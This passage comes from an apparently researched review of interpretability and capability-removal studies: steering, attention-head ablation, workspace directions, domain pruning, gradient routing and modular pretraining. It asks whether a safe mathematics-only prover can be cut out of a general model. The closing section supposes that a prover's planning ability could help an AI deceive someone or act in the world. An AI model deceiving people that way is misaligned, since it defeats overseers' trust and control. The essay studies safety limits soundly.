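Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The distilled model answered 300 questions in basic logic, geometry and probability, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked, fewer than 2% of the total. The researchers then ran the base Llama model over the same texts and computed

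$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{all}}$$

The first term is the average residual stream at layer 10 of 32, taken 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracks. The second is the average over all kinds of sentences.

Adding *v* to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction computed from the distilled model itself had a similar effect, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Base Llama therefore already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and distillation seems to have taught the model to backtrack in response to it.

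This direction is probably one trigger among several. Adding it can cause backtracking, but the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it, and it is active throughout much of the text. Counting "wait" is also a rough measure of backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences picked out by the count as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the strongest steering checked. The experiment used one model and did not test whether the direction triggers backtracking in, for example, a legal argument.

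A model can backtrack without writing words such as "wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of text and recorded which answer to a multiple-choice question it favoured at each step. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched permanently. In 72% of these switches, the answer it dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. These behavioural results do not show which components produce the switch.

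### Steering a base model through a long solution

Reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model when to use abilities it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea on nine pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a reasoning model. Their method had three steps:

1. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its solutions and used a small network to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. The categories are meant to capture operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
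2. For each category, they trained a direction to add to the base model's residual stream, a little over a third of the way through its layers. The training pushed the base model towards the token that the reasoning model would write.
3. They ran both models side by side on new problems. When the two predicted the same next token, the hybrid wrote it. When they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the base model wrote the token with that category's direction added.

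The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

The table shows some of the results on 500 problems from MATH.

| Base model | Further training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
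| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

On average across three mathematical tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use its existing abilities, while distillation also installs new ones. They add that the figure for distilled models could instead be low because their training failed to find some directions.

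The share of the gap recovered also differed between easy and hard problems, which the 76% figure does not show. The hybrids for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning recovered 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K, but only 50% and 60% on MATH. So the claim that the base model already has the ability to reason is best supported for grade-school problems and for the two smallest models. Training raised those two models' MATH scores by 9 and 20 points, compared with 24 and 35 points for the two larger ones.

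Both the direction and the timing of the steering matter. In control experiments on two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and using random directions made the hybrid less accurate than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the 32B model and nothing for the 1.5B model.

Even with these controls, the design's main weakness is that the reasoning model runs throughout and guides the base model closely. In the 32B pair trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered 12% of the tokens on MATH. At that rate, the reasoning model would choose among up to 15 directions about 120 times in a 1,000-token solution. The experiment shows that the base model can do much of the work under this guidance, but it doesn't show which part of the reasoning model provides the guidance.

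Ward and colleagues studied the same Llama pair, and the two results are consistent. The base model contains a direction that precedes backtracking, but steering the base model with its own directions does not make it reason like the distilled model. Distillation must also have changed what later layers do with such signals.

All three tests that Venhoff and colleagues used are mathematical. They derived the categories using questions from many subjects, but they report that the categories lean towards mathematics and often include numerical calculation. Checking a result is a general operation in principle, but the experiment does not show whether the direction for it also works when the model checks a historical claim.

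### Attention heads that appear during further training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for emergent attention heads, meaning those that appear in a reasoning model's circuit but not in its base model's. They then set 5 to 10 heads at a time to zero in two distilled models and tested the models on two American mathematics competitions, AIME and the easier AMC, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

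| Model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 66.2% | 18.6% |
| 1.5B | Emergent heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 59.0% | 17.1% |
| 1.5B | Heads only in the base model's circuit | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.0% | 12.1% |
| 1.5B | Heads from a TriviaQA circuit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.9% | 35.3% |
| 7B | Emergent heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 78.3% | 35.8% |
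| 7B | Heads only in the base model's circuit | 53.3% | 43.3% | 83.1% | 37.3% |
| 7B | Heads from a TriviaQA circuit | 50.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% | 34.3% |

These results give little support to the existence of dedicated reasoning heads. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall from 30.0% to 26.6% is a single problem. The 7B model solved four more of the 2024 problems without its emergent heads than with them. Because the models' outputs are partly random, changes of this size could easily be due to chance. The 1.5B model's GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they are not evidence about its ability in science.

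The clearest effect in the table came from removing the factual-recall heads, which reduced the 1.5B model's score to zero on every test. The model may need these heads to process any text, or zeroing them may have put it into a state that never occurs normally. Removing the 7B model's factual-recall heads did not have the same effect.

The method for finding the heads is also questionable. The paired texts were the openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" from a reasoning model and "To determine the molecular" from a base model. Heads that distinguish these openings may control the style of an answer and contribute little to solving the problem.

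Park and colleagues got stronger effects when they trained a 1.5B mathematics model themselves. After the model had learned to imitate written solutions, zeroing about ten of the new heads sharply lowered its scores on every benchmark, often to near zero. Under reinforcement learning, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and few remained at the end. Halving the output of one set of these heads lowered the model's AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3% (four problems to one) but raised its MATH score from 56% to 63%, so heads that help with one kind of mathematics can hinder another.

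Park and colleagues interpret this much as Venhoff and colleagues do, with distillation adding pathways and reinforcement learning mostly adjusting existing ones. Nepal and colleagues found that a model's critical layers stay in place after further training, which is compatible with both.

Qwen3-8B allows a cleaner comparison because users can turn its long chain of thought on or off without changing its weights. The model solved 80.0% of the AIME 2024 problems with it on and 30.0% with it off. The benefit extends to science questions, since its GPQA score was 63.1% with it on and 44.9% with it off. Park and colleagues found no heads used only in the "on" mode. The two modes' circuits largely overlapped, though the "off" mode used more heads. At least at the level of heads, much of this model's skill at long problems therefore seems to come from using the same components for thousands of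 tokens.

### A workspace that reasoning shares with other tasks

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence that multi-step reasoning uses shared mechanisms. It describes a small set of directions in Claude models that represent the concepts a model is using, including ones that never appear in its output. The paper compares this set to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a limited channel through which specialized processes share information.

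To find the directions, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same position *t* and every later position *t′*, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying this matrix by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to write "spider" now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the residual stream.

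Neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer mentions a spider, but the "spider" direction is active in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers then exchanged the activity along "spider" with the activity along "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

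The workspace also holds plans. When the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the direction for "fight" was active before the model began the second line. Replacing that direction with the one for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme influenced the word before it.

When Claude Opus 4.5 processed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reached the top of the ranking at successively later layers. The workspace can therefore hold the intermediate results of a calculation. But in a test that swapped one concept for another across several kinds of question, swaps of number words worked poorly, while swaps of countries worked best. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or that its representations of numbers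 may not line up with the directions for number words. The first explanation would fit the evidence that models calculate in specialized late MLPs.

To test what the model can do without the workspace, the researchers removed the ten most active of these directions at every position, over a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the intact model was about to write, so that the ablation would disrupt reasoning rather than output. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the model still wrote fluently, and that it classified the sentiment of texts, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from passages about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, and its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller intact model.

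This pattern suggests that multi-step reasoning depends on machinery that models also use to write summaries and poems. It also casts doubt on some controls in earlier experiments. Christ and colleagues judged their ablation selective for mathematics largely because multiple-choice scores changed little. But multiple-choice scores also change little when the workspace is removed, so an ablation that damaged the workspace could pass their test.

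The ablation removes different directions at each position, depending on what is active there, so the workspace is not a fixed set of parts, like neurons or heads, that an engineer could keep or discard. Anthropic also reports that far more components read from and write to these directions than to ordinary ones, by a factor of about a hundred in some parts of the network, which makes the workspace almost the opposite of a self-contained module. Outsiders can check the method using Anthropic's released code and demonstration on open models, but the published ablations are on its own closed models.

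### Connectivity as a correlate of reasoning

If no small set of heads explains reasoning, the pattern of relations among all the heads might. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, treated each attention head as a node in a network and connected the quarter of all pairs whose activity was most similar across 400 abstract rule puzzles. They then measured how far the network resembles a "small world", in which a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other and any two nodes are only a few links apart:

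$$\text{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}} \cdot \frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here *C* measures clustering, *E* is higher when paths are shorter, and the subscript marks the values for random networks in which each node has the same number of links.

Among six open models, those that predicted the puzzle answers better also had a higher index. On the easier puzzles, the index ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.2 1B to 1.82 for Qwen3 14B. Across seven stages in the training of Pythia-6.9B, the index on these puzzles rose from 0.68 to 1.01 as the model's predictions improved.

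Both results are weak evidence about reasoning because many other properties change along with it. Ranking the six models by size gives the same order, apart from a tie between two models with 8 billion weights. Any property that grows with size or training would show the same correlation. The index also describes the whole network, so even a causal link would not locate reasoning in particular heads.

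Huang and colleagues also deleted 50% or 70% of the models' weights, sparing more of the weights in heads that connect mainly within their own cluster. This preserved performance, measured mainly by how well the models predict ordinary text, better than other ways of distributing the deletions. Choosing the heads with GSM8K problems worked about as well as choosing them with science or general-knowledge questions. With 70% of the weights in Llama 3 8B deleted, perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) was 42.6 with the GSM8K problems, 41.1 with the science questions and 40.8 with the general-knowledge questions, compared with 55.9 without the method. By this measure, the heads that matter when the model does mathematics seem to be useful for text in general.

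### Models that write formal proofs

The mathematical tests in these experiments were GSM8K, MATH, AIME and AMC, which are scored only on the final answer. None of the experiments involved a model that writes proofs in Lean or another formal language, so claims about where such a model's skill is located rest on analogy with models that solve final-answer problems.

The analogy is weakest for calculation, the skill with the best evidence of localization. A prover needs to do little calculation itself, because Lean has standard commands that verify statements such as 36 + 59 = 95. It does need to recall the names of theorems in Lean's library, write valid code, choose intermediate claims, and respond to error messages. If the workspace results carry over, it would choose and hold those claims using mechanisms it also uses for summaries and poems. Recalling theorems might resemble factual recall,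 which seems to use different late components from calculation.

A prover could still rely less than general reasoning models on the internal signals that lead to backtracking, because Lean detects invalid steps. But an error message shows only that a step failed, and a false lemma can produce the same message as a badly written proof of a true one. The model still has to judge whether to repair the step or abandon the plan.

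## Whether a mathematics-only model can be cut out of a general one

The proposal to extract a safe prover from a general model depends on four premises:

1. Mathematical skill has components that researchers can identify.
2. Those components are sufficient for mathematics when the rest of the model is gone.
3. The components that mathematics needs do not also carry the abilities that engineers want to remove.
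4. Once engineers have removed an ability, it does not come back.

The evidence for identifiable components is fairly good for calculation but much weaker for planning a solution. In calculation, a few attention heads deliver the operands and a small share of the late MLP neurons produces the result. Most experiments so far offer little help with the other three premises, because they test what a model loses when components are deleted, while extraction requires keeping some components and deleting everything else.

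### Deleting a skill and keeping it

Suppose mathematics and reading each need 15% of a model's weights, and 13% of the weights serve both. That leaves 2% that serve only mathematics and 2% that serve only reading. For simplicity, a skill in this example works only if all its weights are in place. The table shows what happens when an engineer keeps different parts of the model.

| Weights kept | Share of the model | Mathematics | Reading |
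|---|---|---|---|
| All except those for mathematics alone | 98% | Works no longer | Works |
| Only those for mathematics alone | 2% | Works no longer | Works no longer |
| Those for mathematics alone and the shared ones | 15% | Works | Works no longer |
| All except the shared ones | 87% | Works no longer | Works no longer |

MathNeuro, the method Christ and colleagues use to find mathematical weights, subtracts the shared weights, so in this model it would find only the 2% that are not shared. Deleting those weights would remove the model's mathematical ability, but a model reduced to them could do nothing, because a working solver needs all 15%. The subtraction discards 87% of the weights a solver needs (13/15), which is close to the proportion in Llama 3.2 1B.

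The extraction in the third row of the table succeeds. The model can no longer read because the engineer has deleted the 2% that only reading uses. If reading used only the 13% it shares with mathematics, any model that kept its mathematics could also read. So extraction depends less on whether mathematics has components of its own than on whether the unwanted abilities do. An engineer would need to find the components specific to each unwanted ability and delete them without damaging mathematics.

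In real models, unlike this one, skills degrade gradually, and weights that seem unimportant for every skill can matter a good deal once most of the other weights are gone.

### Pruning a model for one domain

Engineers prune models, which means deleting some of their weights, mainly to save memory and computation. Some have tried to keep one domain in the process. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor*, did this for medicine and law with two Llama 2 models. Their method, D-Pruner, first estimates how much each weight matters for general text. It then adds a penalty to the loss on the domain's text:

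$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda \sum_m G_m \,(W'_m - W_m)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token, $G_m$ is the general importance of weight *m*, $W_m$ is its value, $W'_m$ is the value that training on the domain would give it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D-Pruner uses this loss to estimate how much damage deleting each weight would do, then deletes the half of each layer's weights that seem to matter least.

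The method is thus meant to keep the shared weights along with the specific ones. Without the penalty, the pruned model was slightly worse at predicting medical text, with a perplexity of 7.23 instead of 6.96. The small difference suggests that medical text alone is enough to identify most of the shared weights. The next table shows the perplexity (lower is better) of the 7-billion-weight model as D-Pruner deletes more of it.

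| Weights deleted | Medical text | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.49 | 2.26 |
| 30% | 5.61 | 2.31 |
| 50% | 6.96 | 2.72 |
| 60% | 15.19 | 4.59 |
| 70% | 223.63 | 84.25 |

In D-Pruner's results, the model loses little performance when half its weights are removed but is nearly useless when 70% are. The extraction in the invented example removes 85%. Further training after pruning might allow deeper cuts, as it did when Yu and Ananiadou pruned the late neurons of Llama-7B, but D-Pruner's results come from pruning alone.

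Zhang and colleagues also compared the weights that D-Pruner keeps for medicine, for law and for general text. Any two of these selections have most of their weights in common, although the researchers call them "quite different" because the shared weights make up as little as 35% of a weight matrix. Each selection keeps only half of the matrix, so a shared part of 35% means that 70% of the weights in one selection are also in the other. Two random selections would share 25% of the matrix, and two identical ones would share 50%.

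The researchers wanted a cheaper model and tested the pruned models only on medical and legal tasks, so their results don't show whether a model pruned for medicine could still, for example, write code. *FineScope* (2025) takes a similar approach with larger units. It uses a domain dataset to decide which blocks of a model to remove, then trains what is left on that domain.

### Pruning a model for mathematics

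Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025) tested mathematics directly in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*. They scored the weights of four open models with Wanda, which MathNeuro also uses, on 128 samples from a dataset of mathematical problems. They deleted the lowest-scoring half of the weights without retraining and tested the models on GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Share of accuracy kept |
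|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 17.8% | 11.0% | 62% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 26.8% | 21.7% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.9% | 27.8% | 85% |
| Gemma 7B | 46.4% | 36.2% | 78% |

For each model, the researchers tried three mathematical datasets and reported the best result, so the figures slightly overstate how well the method works. Samples of mathematics always worked better than general web text, which means the choice of weights did matter for mathematics.

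However, pruning for mathematics did not leave a mathematics-only model. Accuracy on commonsense questions was about the same whichever samples guided the pruning, and it fell by only 1.7 to 3.2 points with the samples that best preserved it. A model pruned for mathematics therefore seems to have lost more of its mathematics than of its common sense. This may be partly because commonsense tests are mostly multiple-choice. Models pruned for mathematics also lost little of their coding ability, and models pruned for code lost little of their mathematics.

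Puccioni and colleagues report detailed scores outside the target domain only for programming languages. They pruned CodeLlama 13B separately for each of four languages and measured how many short programming problems each version could solve in ten attempts.

| Pruned for | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 71.0% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 67.7% |
| Python | **61.0%** | 55.2% | 54.2% | 59.3% |
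| Java | 56.1% | **60.1%** | 54.2% | 55.6% |
| C++ | 56.0% | 54.2% | **57.1%** | 56.3% |
| JavaScript | 56.7% | 55.7% | 50.9% | **60.2%** |

Each version is best at its own language, typically by three to five points. But the version pruned for Java still solves 56.1% of the Python problems, 79% as many as the intact model. Puccioni and colleagues conclude that they extracted language-specific models. That description is fair if the goal is to save memory, but not if the goal is safety, because the unwanted skills survived almost as well as the wanted one.

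The researchers also compared the weights that remained in pruned versions of Gemma. Two versions pruned with different mathematical datasets were more alike than a version pruned for mathematics and one pruned for translation. This supports the premise that mathematics has identifiable components, but the researchers show the comparison only for Gemma, the model with the clearest differences.

Keeping half the weights therefore seems to keep too much of the model to remove its other skills, while keeping 30% ruined the language ability of the model that D-Pruner pruned. Extracting a useful model would require selecting weights better than either method did, or repairing the model afterwards.

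### Training sparse models

Ordinary training does not push a model to keep its skills separate, so some researchers change the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI set almost all of a model's weights to zero by keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, which left each neuron with few connections and little capacity to serve several purposes.

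They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over the training text. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall performance, and the circuit for quotation marks had nine. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

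This is stronger evidence of sufficiency than exists for most circuits, because the fixed averages contain no information about the particular example. But the tasks are tiny, and a circuit that is sufficient for short examples may fail on longer ones. The circuit that computes how deeply a list is nested averages a signal over the whole text, so it gives wrong answers for long lists, as does the full model.

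Gao and colleagues describe their models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and unlikely ever to match leading systems. Scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable remains difficult.

Even in weight-sparse models, the parts are not exclusive to one task. The two neurons and two attention channels central to the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Individual weights are still easier to interpret than in ordinary models, where the same weight can take part in many circuits. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a person can describe what many individual weights do in sparse models but not in ordinary ones.

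### Deciding in advance where a model learns a subject

Another approach leaves the network dense and controls which parts learn from which texts. Training uses gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the error on a text. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some gradients depending on the text. For example, they let only a chosen region of the network learn from passages about viruses, then delete that region after training.

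In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens connected with virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on virology texts by 1.69, but it raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, because the rest of the model had come to depend on them. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and let it relearn from two virology passages. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 higher than at the start on virology and 0.03 higher on general text, so the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on virology and 3% less on general text. The method did separate virology from general text, but only modestly, and the separation appeared only after the retraining.

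The method can work even when engineers label only some of the relevant texts. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove the subject of forests and trees from a smaller model. When some of the stories on this subject carried no label, routing removed it better than training a new model without the labelled stories did. They attribute this to "absorption". Once a region has learned about forests from labelled stories, it also helps with unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network learns less about the subject. An earlier design, DEMix, gives each domain its own MLP and uses only that one for the domain's texts. It removed the subject only when every forest story had a label, because the general MLP learned from the unlabelled ones.

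Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the technique. They set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Training on texts labelled as biology changed only these parts. They switched the parts off for a sample of the other texts, so that the model learned to work without them, and trained the whole model as usual on the rest. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia this way, then set the biology parts to zero.

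This worked better than leaving biology articles out of the training text, because the model predicted biology less well at any given level of general performance. The finished model was as good on general topics as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. In a separate test, the researchers measured how much of an unlabelled subject leaked into the rest of the network. After the deletion, a model trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

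Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects and to models of up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject beside the MLP in every layer. The output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, or core, and each $m_i$ is a switch that is 1 if the module for subject *i* is on and 0 if it is off. Texts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp train the matching module, and some of them also train the core. One training run therefore yields models with different combinations of subjects. By the researchers' account, switching a module off has nearly the same effect as never having trained on its subject, and the effect grows with the size of the model.

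The researchers measure ability by how far through its training an ordinary model first did equally well. In their experiment on children's stories, the model scored 95% on retained story categories and 94% on core stories. It also scored 61% on one of the removed categories, where a model that had never seen that category scored 65% on this measure. The core had learned enough from other stories to write fairly well about a topic it had missed, without any special module for it. Story categories are more alike than virology and Lisp, so this case is probably among the hardest for removal.

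In all these experiments, the core is always on, and the modules only add to it. A mathematics-only model would need a mathematics module that works without a general core, but GRAM's training doesn't prepare any module to work alone. GRAM also has no mathematics module. Its core was trained on web text, general scientific papers and most programming languages, so any mathematical skill the model has is probably in the core.

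Engineers could instead make mathematics and a minimum of language the core, and route everything else to modules they later delete. Text on the subjects to be removed would then be nearly all of the training text, a far larger share than in the method's tests. In the realistic experiment, there was 1% as much of this text as core text, and in the one with children's stories, it was 20% of all the text. It might be simpler to train a new model on mathematics alone, but that model would not be cut out of a general one, and these studies don't show how good at mathematics it would be.

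### Experts for separate subjects

Many large models already have modules of a kind. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. Developers normally train the router with the rest of the model, only to improve predictions, so it need not sort tokens by subject. An expert that handles many digits could also handle dates and addresses. A developer would have to ablate an expert and test the model on several skills before calling that expert mathematical.

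Designers can choose which domain each expert handles, as in DEMix, and Han and colleagues mention a recent model by AlKhamissi and colleagues with "brain-aligned experts". *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. But experts replace only the MLPs. The embeddings and attention heads are usually shared across subjects, so a mathematics expert would still need them to bring the operands of a sum together.

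*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to models that have already been trained. It adds small sets of new weights, called adapters, and leaves the model's own weights fixed. The researchers used models with up to 32 billion weights and believe their experiments are the largest use of gradient routing so far. This approach can collect newly learned behaviour in adapters that can be removed, but it can't extract mathematics from the original model, because the fixed weights still contain everything the model learned before.

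### How removed abilities return

Shilov and colleagues also measured how quickly a model relearns biology. They trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost the subject. One of the models had gone through conventional unlearning, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of a subject.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to recover it |
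|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out articles on biology | 85 million tokens |
| Also leaving out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million tokens |
| Routing biology to its own parts and deleting them | 92 million tokens |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). After unlearning, the model needed about a tenth of that amount to recover, so most of its biology knowledge had probably survived in a form it no longer used. After routing and deletion, it needed about two thirds of the original amount.

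Extraction starts with a model that has already learned everything, so it is closer to unlearning than to routing. It deletes weights instead of just scrambling representations, but this may not help much. Cloud and colleagues cite research in which models quickly relearned a concept after pruning had removed it. The invented model illustrates a possible reason. After an engineer extracts its mathematics, further training has to restore only the 2% of weights that served reading alone, because the 13% that reading shares with mathematics is still there.

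Roland and colleagues tested whether a removed subject could be recovered by training their models on about half a million tokens of it. Models with the module removed recovered less than unlearned models did, but the researchers note that someone with much more data or compute should be able to recover part of a subject even in a model that was never trained on it.

How much this matters depends on who controls the weights. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, while a developer who keeps them private can choose to train the model only on proofs. But even that developer may need general text. Pruning reduces accuracy, which further training can partly restore, and Cloud and colleagues needed general text to repair their model. If an extracted prover needs it too, the training could bring back some of the abilities the engineers wanted to remove. Training the prover on formal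 proofs alone would reduce this risk, but no experiment here tests whether that would be enough.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, just as filtering the training text is. The better a prover handles unfamiliar definitions, the more easily it could probably use a description of a subject it has never learned.

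### How much a prover could do without

The strongest argument for extraction concerns formal proof. A prover could receive its problem as a statement in Lean, so it would not need to interpret a word problem, and Lean's commands would do the arithmetic. It might therefore need far fewer shared weights than a model that solves word problems. Much of the risk of a general model also comes from knowledge that proofs rarely need, such as how pathogens spread or how to break into a computer.

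Some evidence suggests that knowledge can be separated from inference. The edit by Merullo and colleagues damaged recall of rare facts far more than logical reasoning, and Han and colleagues found little overlap between the top neurons for formal reasoning and those for reasoning about people. The training methods also seem to separate subjects more cleanly in larger models. An optimist could expect an extracted prover to know little about the world and to need teaching in any dangerous subject almost from the beginning. However, a prover's memory for theorem names may rely on the same kind of narrowly used directions as rare facts.

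Lean is a programming language, so a model that writes proofs in it is writing code. Mathematics and code share many neurons in the models that Han and colleagues studied, and the models that Puccioni and colleagues pruned for mathematics kept most of their coding ability. There is also little reason to expect that engineers could keep Lean and delete Python, because a model pruned for Java kept much of its Python ability. Coding is one of the abilities engineers would most want to remove, because programs, unlike proofs, can act on other computers.

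Some unwanted abilities may also have few dedicated components to delete. Han and colleagues' ablations did far less damage within the social domain than within formal reasoning. If models understand people largely through general components that they also use for reading, a prover that needs those components will keep some of that understanding.

The sceptic's case is strongest for planning. A model that can pursue a proof over thousands of tokens, notice that its approach is failing and choose another has abilities that would also help it deceive someone or carry out a plan in the world. Removing its knowledge of virology would leave those abilities intact. The logic subspace that Kean and Boix-Adsera isolated does not weaken this case, because it seems to encode only whether a single step is valid. Engineers who want a prover without general planning would need to show that planning a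 proof uses different components from planning anything else, and the experiments with Anthropic's workspace suggest that it does not.
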